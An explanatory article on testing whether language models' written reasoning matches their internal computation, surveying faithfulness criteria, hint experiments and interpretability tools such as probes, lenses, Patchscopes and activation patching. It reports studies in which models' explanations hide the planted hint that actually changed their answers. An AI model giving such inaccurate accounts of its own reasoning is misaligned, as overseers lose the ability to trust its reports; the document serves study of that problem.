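# Checking a language model's stated reasoning against the intermediate results inside it

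## Stated reasoning and the intermediate results inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When asked a question, most current models will write out the steps that supposedly led to their answer, either before the answer or afterwards if a user asks. Many people rely on these written steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that 21.7 percent of the papers base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps reflect what the model computed. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 relied on this assumption.

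Researchers can check that assumption, at least partly, by recording the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. If a problem takes two steps, they may be able to recover the result of the first step from those numbers and compare it with what the model wrote. How much this comparison proves depends on how these models work.

### From tokens to an answer

Before a model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest as repeated addition. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position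 at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. Researchers call that running vector the residual stream. For one position, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, MHA stands for the attention block and FFN for the feed-forward block.

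An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector, so even a ten-token prompt yields 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million unlabeled numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps in a row the model can complete before producing the next token.

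### Intermediate variables

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" as its running example. The obvious route to the answer goes from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon appears in neither the question nor the answer. He is an intermediate variable, a value that a model must work out on the way to an answer if it takes a particular route. In a two-step factual question like this one, the intermediate variable is usually called the bridge entity.

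The words "if it takes the route in question" matter because a model can reach the same answer by different routes. Adding 17 + 25 + 48 from left to right gives a subtotal of 42 and a total of 90. Adding from right to left gives a subtotal of 73 and the same total. The total therefore doesn't show which route the model took, but a subtotal of 42 inside it would point to the first and 73 to the second. A model that had met this exact sum often enough in training might also take a shortcut and recall 90 without a subtotal.

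Factual questions have shortcuts too. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model might go straight from the song to Yoko Ono because the two are so closely associated. Biran and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which the model still answers correctly with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". They also check that the model can name the performer when asked only for that. These checks make shortcuts less likely in the remaining questions but can't rule them out. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites work in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed direct shortcuts.

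Models sometimes hold intermediate results that they don't write down. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave the model a multi-step maths problem and found the intermediate steps in its activations, in the right order, though none of them appeared in the text.

### Answering at once, reasoning first, explaining afterwards

When a model answers immediately, it gives no stated reasoning to check. It must compute the first token of its answer in one pass through its layers, and Pan and colleagues review theory and experiments showing that the number of layers limits how many steps a model can chain in that pass. Immediate answers are useful mainly as a baseline for what the model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

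A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Readers naturally take it as a description of how the model is reaching that answer, for example by identifying John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. The chain also affects the computation, because once the model has written "John Lennon", those tokens are input to every later pass, just as if the user had typed them. Pan and colleagues describe the written text as an external memory. They note that a longer chain lets the model perform more steps in a row, which lifts the limit set by the number of layers.

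A written step can be part of a model's actual computation even if the model hadn't worked it out before it began writing. Suppose a model writes "17 + 25 = 42" and then "42 + 48 = 90". It may have computed 42 only just before writing it, then used the written 42 in the next addition. Failing to find 42 in the activations at the end of the question therefore wouldn't show that the written steps were fabricated.

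A chain can help a model for reasons other than its content, and assuming otherwise is the opposite mistake. Pan and colleagues discuss experiments in which models solved hard problems while producing only dots in place of reasoning. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, whatever the token is.

A post-hoc explanation is a claim about how the model reached an answer it has already given. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that the model produces this explanation in a separate computation, with the finished answer in its context. Attention can reach back to the positions where the model settled on the answer, so the model might draw on what it computed there, but it could just as well construct a plausible story from the question and the answer. A post-hoc explanation also can't be defended the way a chain of thought can, because a step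 written after the answer can't have contributed to the answer by being written. If the explanation names John Lennon as the link, it is true only if the model used him internally, without writing his name, when it produced the answer.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Correctness is a third property, and an explanation can easily have some of the three without the others. Suppose a model is asked to add 17, 25 and 48. If it recalls the answer, 90, from memory and then presents a column addition, its explanation is plausible and correct in every line, but unfaithful. If it internally computes 17 + 25 as 43, writes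 43 and arrives at 91, its explanation is faithful but incorrect.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw two practical rules from this. People should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, since a reader who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Researchers also should not grade it against correct answers or model solutions, because these bring in what the model ought to have done. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would show them that the output was right, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached it.

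Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further into four conditions. Each stated step should be causally relevant, so a step fails if it can be replaced with its opposite without changing the answer. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning and not on an undisclosed factor, such as a hint in the prompt. The account should be complete, disclosing every critical cause. It should also be sound, meaning that the reasoning is good. They call the four conditions jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second position is better, because if faithfulness required soundness, an accurate record of a mistake could never count as faithful.

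Researchers disagree most about completeness. In a common test, they add a hint to the prompt ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B"), keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and call the chain of thought unfaithful if it never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three smaller models and got the usual result, with at least 80 percent of the chains failing. But they argue that a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete, because a short text can't report everything that goes on in a network with many parallel pathways. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change what the model writes in its chain of thought, and that the changed text can then shift the answer.

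Their sampling experiment supports them only in part. With 16 chains per question, one model had a nearly 0.9 chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra samples hardly helped for hints placed in metadata or visual marks. A mention in one chain also doesn't help someone who reads one of the other fifteen. But Barez and colleagues also don't ask for a full transcript, only for the causally important parts, so the dispute is over which omissions are serious. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

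### Why the text alone cannot settle it

Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases.

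Behaviour alone shows that the sentence changed the answers and that the explanations almost never mentioned it. It doesn't show whether the expert's opinion affected the computation inside the model while it wrote the explanation. The opinion may have had no effect at that stage, or it may have shaped the explanation without being named. The transcripts would look the same in either case, so collecting more of them would not help. Even when an explanation mentions the expert, this is weak evidence that the opinion influenced the answer, since a model can mention the expert and choose its answer on other grounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that tests of faithfulness use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary from one task or model to another.

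### Comparing the text with the inside

A model's activations provide a second source of evidence, alongside its stated reasoning. A researcher can choose any intermediate result, such as "John Lennon", and check whether it appears in each.

| | Stated in the text | Not stated in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Found inside | The account may be right, or the variable may be present but idle | The text may omit a step that mattered, or the variable may be idle |
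| Not found inside | The model may have taken a shortcut and described another route; the method may have missed the variable; or the model may have worked it out only while writing | The model may have taken a different route, which the text may or may not describe accurately |

Timing matters most when the variable appears in both the stated reasoning and the activations. Once the model has written "John Lennon", a researcher learns almost nothing from finding John Lennon in the activations at those tokens, because the name is already in the input. A reading taken before the name appears is much more informative.

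A model's written reasoning can match its computation even when John Lennon appears in neither. Suppose the model takes Paul McCartney to be the performer, writes "Paul McCartney" and answers with the name of McCartney's wife. A search for John Lennon would find nothing in the text or the activations, and that result wouldn't show whether the two match. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, therefore check whether a wrong bridge entity named in the chain also appears inside the model. If it does, they count the text and the activations as agreeing and call the case "faithful but wrong". If it doesn't, they count a mismatch. Without this check, a comparison built around the correct solution would partly measure correctness again, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

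### What the evidence has to show

"Found inside" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest meaning is that the variable is decodable, so a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) or a lens (a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of words) can recover it. But information can be present without the model using it, and Eftekharizadeh warns against inferring "used" from "present".

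A variable is causally used if changing its value inside the model changes the answer to the one the new value implies. Researchers test this with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. If they replace the activation for John Lennon with one for Johnny Cash, the answer should become his wife, June Carter. A change to some other answer would not be enough, because almost any disturbance to a network can shift its output.

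A successful swap can support part of a model's explanation without supporting all of it. Suppose a model writes that it added 42 and 48 by summing the units and carrying the one. A researcher changes the subtotal 42 inside the model to 43, and the answer moves from 90 to 91. This shows that the model used the subtotal, but it might have estimated the rough size of the total along one pathway and worked out the last digit along another, without carrying anything. To support the explanation, the evidence also has to show that the model used the subtotal in the way it described.

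Failed tests should be interpreted with the same caution. For Eftekharizadeh, a failed test means only "not established", since the variable may be in a part of the network that nobody examined or in a form that the method can't detect. Barez and colleagues add that models often have redundant pathways, so when researchers block one, another takes over. The answer may then stay the same even though the model had been using the blocked pathway to produce it. They also define a more modest target than faithfulness, a "causal" chain of thought, in which every written step corresponds to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer. Such a chain can still omit an equally important parallel pathway.

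## Reading intermediate results from activations

To find out whether a model has computed "John Lennon" before writing the name, a researcher has to recover it from a vector of several thousand unlabeled numbers. She can train a classifier on examples for which she already knows the right value, decode the vector with the machinery the model uses to choose tokens, or feed the vector back into the model and have the model describe it. These methods make different assumptions about how a model stores a value, so one can recover "John Lennon" from a vector when another fails.

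### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer of weights. For an activation $h$ and a variable with a fixed set of possible values, it computes

$$p(\text{value} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible value, $b$ holds one constant for each value, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

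Suppose the variable is the first subtotal in a sum of three numbers. The researcher runs the model on several thousand sums, records the activation at one layer and one token position each time, and labels it with the true subtotal. Without changing the model, she adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probe predicts the labels well, then tries it on new sums. If the probe succeeds on those, the subtotal is decodable at that layer and position. She can repeat the procedure at other layers to find the first one where the subtotal is decodable.

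*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to these methods on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that a person must choose what a linear probe detects and label the examples used to train it. For 17 + 25 + 48, a probe for the left-to-right subtotal can detect 42. If the model instead added from the right and got 73, the researcher would have to think of that route and train another probe to detect it.

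A probe can also perform part of the computation it is supposed to detect. If an activation stores 17 along one direction and 25 along another, a linear probe can add them, because addition is a linear operation. The probe would then output 42 even if the model never computed it. This is one reason researchers run control tasks alongside their probes.

### The logit lens

A lens needs no labels because it borrows the model's own last step. After the final layer, the model rescales the residual-stream vector (written "norm" below) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and so produces one score per token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that step to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

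$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Sorting the scores gives the ranked list of tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The method requires no training and works on any model whose weights the researcher has.

The logit lens can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A direction that stands for "spider" in the final layer may therefore already stand for "spider" some layers earlier. If it doesn't, the lens's list of tokens is gibberish. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites work showing that the lens is biased toward certain tokens, becomes unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

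*J-Space* shows the usual pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small 34-layer open model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens returns ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the change of coordinates between layers. It inserts a learned map before the model's last step:

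$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and constant vector $b_\ell$. Training them requires ordinary text but no human labels, because the target is the probability distribution the model produces after its final layer.

Training a map to match the model's final output is a bad way to find intermediate results. Suppose an activation holds "spider", and activations like it usually lead to the answer "eight". A map that turns "spider" into "eight" will match the final output better than one that leaves "spider" unchanged, so training favours the map that hides the intermediate result.

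Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) observed this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a two-step prompt on which the model must get to "red" by way of Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the model onward, with "Mars" lower on its list in some layers. In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the tuned lens was predicting likely outputs without using the activation it was supposed to decode.

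### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction. They measure how the final vector responds to a small change in a middle-layer vector, instead of learning to predict the final output from the middle-layer vector. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each vector, these responses form a 4,096-by-4,096 table called a Jacobian matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the middle-layer vector.

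On any one prompt, the Jacobian mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with the particular use that this prompt makes of it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts and positions:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{texts},\; s \ge t} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $t$ is the position of the nudge and $s$ is the same position or any later one. The averaged matrix then goes into the logit lens formula:

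$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is simply the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens needs no labels either, but it does require a one-time computation. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens for this, though the lens already outperformed the other two with ten sequences. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models' internals, offers precomputed Jacobian lenses for 36 open models.

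*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, gives a plausible explanation for why a nudge would work better than a trained prediction. A trained map learns everything that tends to follow when a model processes text about basketball, including what later layers would compute. A nudge is too small to trigger that later computation, so the Jacobian mostly picks up what is already in the activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a more formal account. It derives conditions under which the averaged Jacobian approximates the best possible linear readout of upcoming output, though real activations meet those conditions only roughly.

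The logit lens reads an activation in terms of the next word, whereas the Jacobian lens also gives weight to words the model might say later. This helps because a model processing the name "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" even when "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. The review attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage to this difference. On the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens returned "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens returned anything relevant.

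### A worked example

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The obvious way to calculate this has two intermediate results, 4 + 17 = 21 and 21 × 2 = 42. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

To look for 21, 42 and 49, the researchers take the activation at the last token of the prompt at each layer they examine. They multiply it by that layer's matrix $J_\ell$, rescale the result and multiply by $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score for that layer, and they check where the three numbers rank.

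None of the three numbers, 21, 42 and 49, ranks highly through roughly the first third of the model. All three then rise together. They separate at about 71 percent of the model's depth, where 21 reaches first place. About eight percentage points deeper, 42 replaces it, and 49 ranks first only in the final layers.

Finding 21 is more informative than finding 42. A model could also reach 42 by multiplying out the bracket, adding 4 × 2 = 8 and 17 × 2 = 34, but it would never produce 21 that way. The reading therefore suggests that the model added the numbers inside the bracket first, and the order of the three numbers fits this too.

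The timing is only approximate, because Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers. Neighbouring readings are about four percentage points apart, and the gap between 21 and 42 covers only about two of them. According to the outside review, this sampling makes it less clear how sharp the division is, but the result is still compelling, partly because a second method locates the numbers in the same bands of layers. That method estimates directions for the numbers from average differences between activations. Gurnee and colleagues also confirmed the order with activation patching.

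If Claude had explained its answer of 49 by saying "I added 4 and 17 to get 21, doubled it to get 42, then added 7", the reading would support the values and their order, but not the claim that Claude doubled 21. The review classifies the Jacobian lens as a tool for finding variables, and such tools reveal little about how the model computes one variable from another.

The lens can also show intermediate results while a model writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven". At the last few layers, it returned the next piece of "crookedly".

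### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they already knew the unspoken intermediate. They counted an intermediate as recovered if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and summarised the results over a range of $k$ values. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions but large on arithmetic with several operations, on rhyming couplets and on prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last on every set and recovered almost nothing from the couplets or from passages that evoke a concept without naming it.

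The lenses rank in nearly the reverse order at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens predicts it best at every depth and the Jacobian lens worst. Someone who chose a lens by how well it predicts the output would therefore choose the one least useful for finding intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers, and they call it very useful in practice. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B, using the same layers, positions and test items, and also found that they agreed in later layers and diverged in earlier ones. That comparison is small, with only 25 suppressed prompts, which are prompts where the model leaves out of its output something that the lens can detect.

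*J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens results on a small model from 2019. At first the lens won in none of the 11 layers tested. When the experimenters kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the matrix, it won in seven, but its top five tokens were then all filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts. Common tokens scored well on the chosen measure whether or not the lens had recovered anything, so a lens's summary score is hard to trust without looking at the tokens behind it. Leaving out the first positions of each text when fitting the lens later brought real improvement in the early layers.

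### Having the model describe the activation

A lens returns isolated tokens. Patchscopes, a framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, returns sentences, by moving an activation into a second prompt and letting the model continue from there. In general terms, the researcher takes the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of a source prompt, applies a function $f$, and writes the result over the vector at layer $\ell^*$ and position $i^*$ of a target prompt:

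$$h^{\text{target}}_{\ell^*,\,i^*} \leftarrow f\left(h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,\,i}\right)$$

In the simplest version, $f$ leaves the vector unchanged, and the method needs a suitable target prompt but no labels or training. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that lists names, each followed by a short description (for example, Syria is a country in the Middle East), and ends with a bare "x". They replaced the vector for "x" with one from a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If the model continued with "John Lennon" and a description of him, they counted John Lennon as present in that vector.

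Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Filters against shortcuts removed about a tenth of them for each model. The final samples were much smaller, with 172 to 656 correctly answered questions per model. They also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own. The six models date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak by current standards, but this is still one of the more detailed studies of where the bridge entity, the answer to the first step, appears inside a model.

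The bridge entity appears early, at the last token of the first step (the end of "Imagine" in the example). The answer appears later, at the last token of the whole question, where Patchscopes recovered it in 71 to 86 percent of correctly answered cases. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the performer of "Imagine" in its early layers, passes the result to the end of the question through its middle layers, and then looks up the spouse.

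The table shows the share of questions for which Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the first step and, in brackets, the average layer at which it first appeared. The last column is from another test, described below the table.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity found, answer correct | Bridge entity found, answer wrong | Wrong answers that a back-patch could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
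| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 66% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 63% |

Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they resolve the first step too late. By the time the bridge entity is available, the model may have passed the layers that store the fact it needs next. To test this, they introduced back-patching. They ran a question, copied a vector from a later layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer, in the same position. This gave the model more layers in which to finish. For 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position, at least one such insertion produced the right answer.

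This result is good evidence that the necessary information was often there and that more processing could produce the correct answer. It is weaker evidence about timing, because a 32-layer model offers 496 combinations of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one of them was enough. The bridge entity also did not consistently appear later when the answer was wrong. Its average layer was later in four of the models but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

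The Patchscopes readings have a similar weakness. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the target prompt and sampled three continuations each time, so a vector from a 32-layer model had 96 chances to yield the right name. The layers above the insertion point also process the vector further, so one that holds only "the performer of Imagine" might turn into "John Lennon" during the second run. In that case, the method shows that the model can get from this vector to John Lennon, but not that it had already done so at the layer the vector came from.

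### Training the translation

SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the model to explain it. The function $f(h) = \alpha h$ only rescales the vector. The right scale differs between vectors, and the model still writes fluent descriptions when the scale is wrong.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, for example, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) inserted a vector that stands for event-handling code. Untrained SelfIE described it as a small hill at one scale, an alarm at another and a formal meeting at a third. The wording of these descriptions gave no sign that they were wrong.

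Pepper and colleagues therefore train the translation while leaving the model itself unchanged. Their simplest useful version adds a learned constant vector:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

In Llama 3.1 8B this amounts to 4,097 trainable numbers. Training requires pairs of vectors and descriptions. For one training set, the researchers recorded activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" on 49,637 Wikipedia topics, subtracted the average activation, and paired each result with some 15 to 20 descriptions of its topic. So the method needs labels, but not for the intermediate variable that a researcher later wants to find.

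They then tested it on two-step questions such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, where the bridge entity is Plato and the answer is Athens. They kept a question only if the model could name the bridge entity when asked directly and could also answer the full question without written reasoning. That left 5,546 questions, 12 percent of the original collection. They sampled 500 of these.

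With ten descriptions per position, trained self-interpretation named the bridge entity for 73.0 percent of the questions at its best layer, compared with 67.0 percent for linear probes at theirs. These probes differ somewhat from the classifier described earlier, since they map an activation to a point in a space of text meanings and pick the closest entity from a fixed set. Pooling all layers and positions raised the figures to 91.0 percent for trained self-interpretation and 85.6 percent for the probes, compared with 56.4 percent for untrained SelfIE.

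Pooling readings makes a method look more dependable than it is for a single reading. Among questions where the trained and untrained versions both succeeded at least once, only 4.26 percent of the trained version's descriptions named the bridge entity. A researcher who didn't already know that the bridge entity was Plato would have to pick him out from many other descriptions. The name generally begins to appear only after the token that identifies the book, which is some evidence that the model isn't guessing from the form of the question, since such a guess could appear earlier.

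Pepper and colleagues also did not apply the test for shortcuts that Biran and colleagues used, so their figures may include questions that the model answered without using the bridge entity.

### Values that a reading can miss

A lens can return only single tokens from the vocabulary, and many names and longer words take several. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. It did well on one-token concepts, but its performance fell sharply as the concepts got longer. For "photosynthesis", its best result was the fragment "phot". Numbers can pose the same problem. The outside review notes that many models split numbers into single digits, and that such a model could still store twenty-two as one concept. A search for 21 and 42 like the one on Claude would not work there, because neither number would have its own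 token.

*Silent Dissent* (2026), which searches for bridge entities in open models, handles multi-word names by taking the first token of each substantial word and using whichever ranks best. However, that token may also begin other words. Gurnee and colleagues instead built a direction for each whole word. They had Claude write passages leading up to a word without using it, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and compared that average with the averages for other words. This "template lens" worked about equally well for short and long words. It covers only about 12,700 words chosen in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate result.

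Depth also limits the Jacobian lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, puts the lens's useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. Past that range, the lens increasingly returns the next token, which is of little use for checking written reasoning. If a model is about to write "42", a researcher who finds 42 in its last layers learns only what the model will write next.

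Below 38 percent of the model's depth, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to decode them. The lens is at least partly responsible. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the Jacobian calculation passes backward through the network, so that fewer errors accumulate before it reaches the early layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens returned "Japan" at layer 2, while the original returned it at layer 14. The improvement was largest in the largest model tested and absent in the smallest ones. It matters especially for two-step questions, because Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in LLaMA 2 13B at about a fifth of the model's depth, where an ordinary Jacobian lens performs worst.

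A model may also use a value without storing it in a form that a lens can decode. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages of text with lines of a regular width. Claude broke its lines at about the right column, which requires tracking the number of characters, yet the Jacobian lens found almost no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When they asked Claude about the length of a line in the same passages, numbers appeared in the lens at many positions. A researcher who had used only the lens on the first task might have concluded that Claude wasn't counting.

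Probes can sometimes fill this gap. In another experiment, a probe for verb tense responded strongly to past-tense sentences while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Conversely, when the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, the lens readings reflected the instruction, with "python" much higher, but a probe for real Python code barely moved because it tracked the code's actual language.

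### Values that the answer may not need

A successful reading can also mislead. According to the outside review, when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many things it knows about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before the text has made clear which of them will matter. Finding "Chicago" at that point doesn't show whether the model will use it. Finding Plato right after *The Republic* is similarly inconclusive, because the model might retrieve him whenever the title appears, whatever the question.

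In the study by Biran and colleagues, Patchscopes found the bridge entity almost as often when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, and in Pythia 6.9B slightly more often. The models had often identified John Lennon, for example, or at least computed a vector from which they could produce his name, but still failed to use that result to name his wife.

A reading can contain all the right words without showing how they are linked. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight". This reading does not show whether the model got "eight" from "spider" or found the two separately.

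## Changing an intermediate result to see whether the answer follows

To find out whether a model got "eight" from "spider", a researcher can change the intermediate result "spider" to "ant" inside the model and see what it answers. If the model was looking up the number of legs for whichever animal it had identified, the answer should become "six". If it had recalled "eight" directly from the wording of the question, the answer should stay the same.

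### Activation patching

The standard version of this experiment uses two prompts that differ in the variable of interest. For example, one asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and the other for the spouse of the performer of "Ring of Fire", so the bridge entities are John Lennon and Johnny Cash. Researchers call the first run clean and the second corrupted, although both prompts are valid. They save the activations from the clean run, then repeat the corrupted run while overwriting one activation with its clean counterpart.

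To measure the effect, they choose a score, such as how strongly the model prefers "Yoko" to "June" as the next token, and compare it across the three runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the score is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch left the corrupted run's score unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores makes prompts comparable even if the model assigns much higher probability to some answers than to others. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the model holds information that affects the answer.

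The map doesn't show what information each activation holds. An early activation may hold only the song's title, and a late one may already hold "Yoko Ono". Patching either could give an effect close to 1 without isolating the representation of John Lennon.

Averaging activations over many prompts helps isolate an intermediate result, because whatever else varies between the prompts should mostly cancel out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies this method to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the lens had returned 21, then 42, then 49. To replace 21 with 30, for example, Gurnee and colleagues would average the activations from many prompts whose first step gives 30, subtract the average from prompts whose first step gives 21, and add the difference to the activation at one layer. If the model uses the result of the first step, its answer should change from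 49 to 67.

Changing 21 moved the answer in this way only at about 71 percent of the model's depth, and had no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked at about 79 percent, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The lens had ranked each number first at about the same depths. The narrow windows make sense because the model no longer needs 21 after doubling it.

### Swapping one concept for another

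Averaging requires many prompts with known intermediate values. The Jacobian lens offers a quicker method, because it assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, and researchers can edit an activation along those directions. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The edit to an activation $h$ is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

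The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives two numbers, $c$, which measure how much of each direction the activation contains, accounting for any overlap between the directions. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers. If the activation contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit removes 5 units of "spider" and adds 5 of "ant". The edit doesn't change any part of the activation that can't be built from these two directions.

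Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then ran the swap on 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the true bridge entity with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's first choice. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

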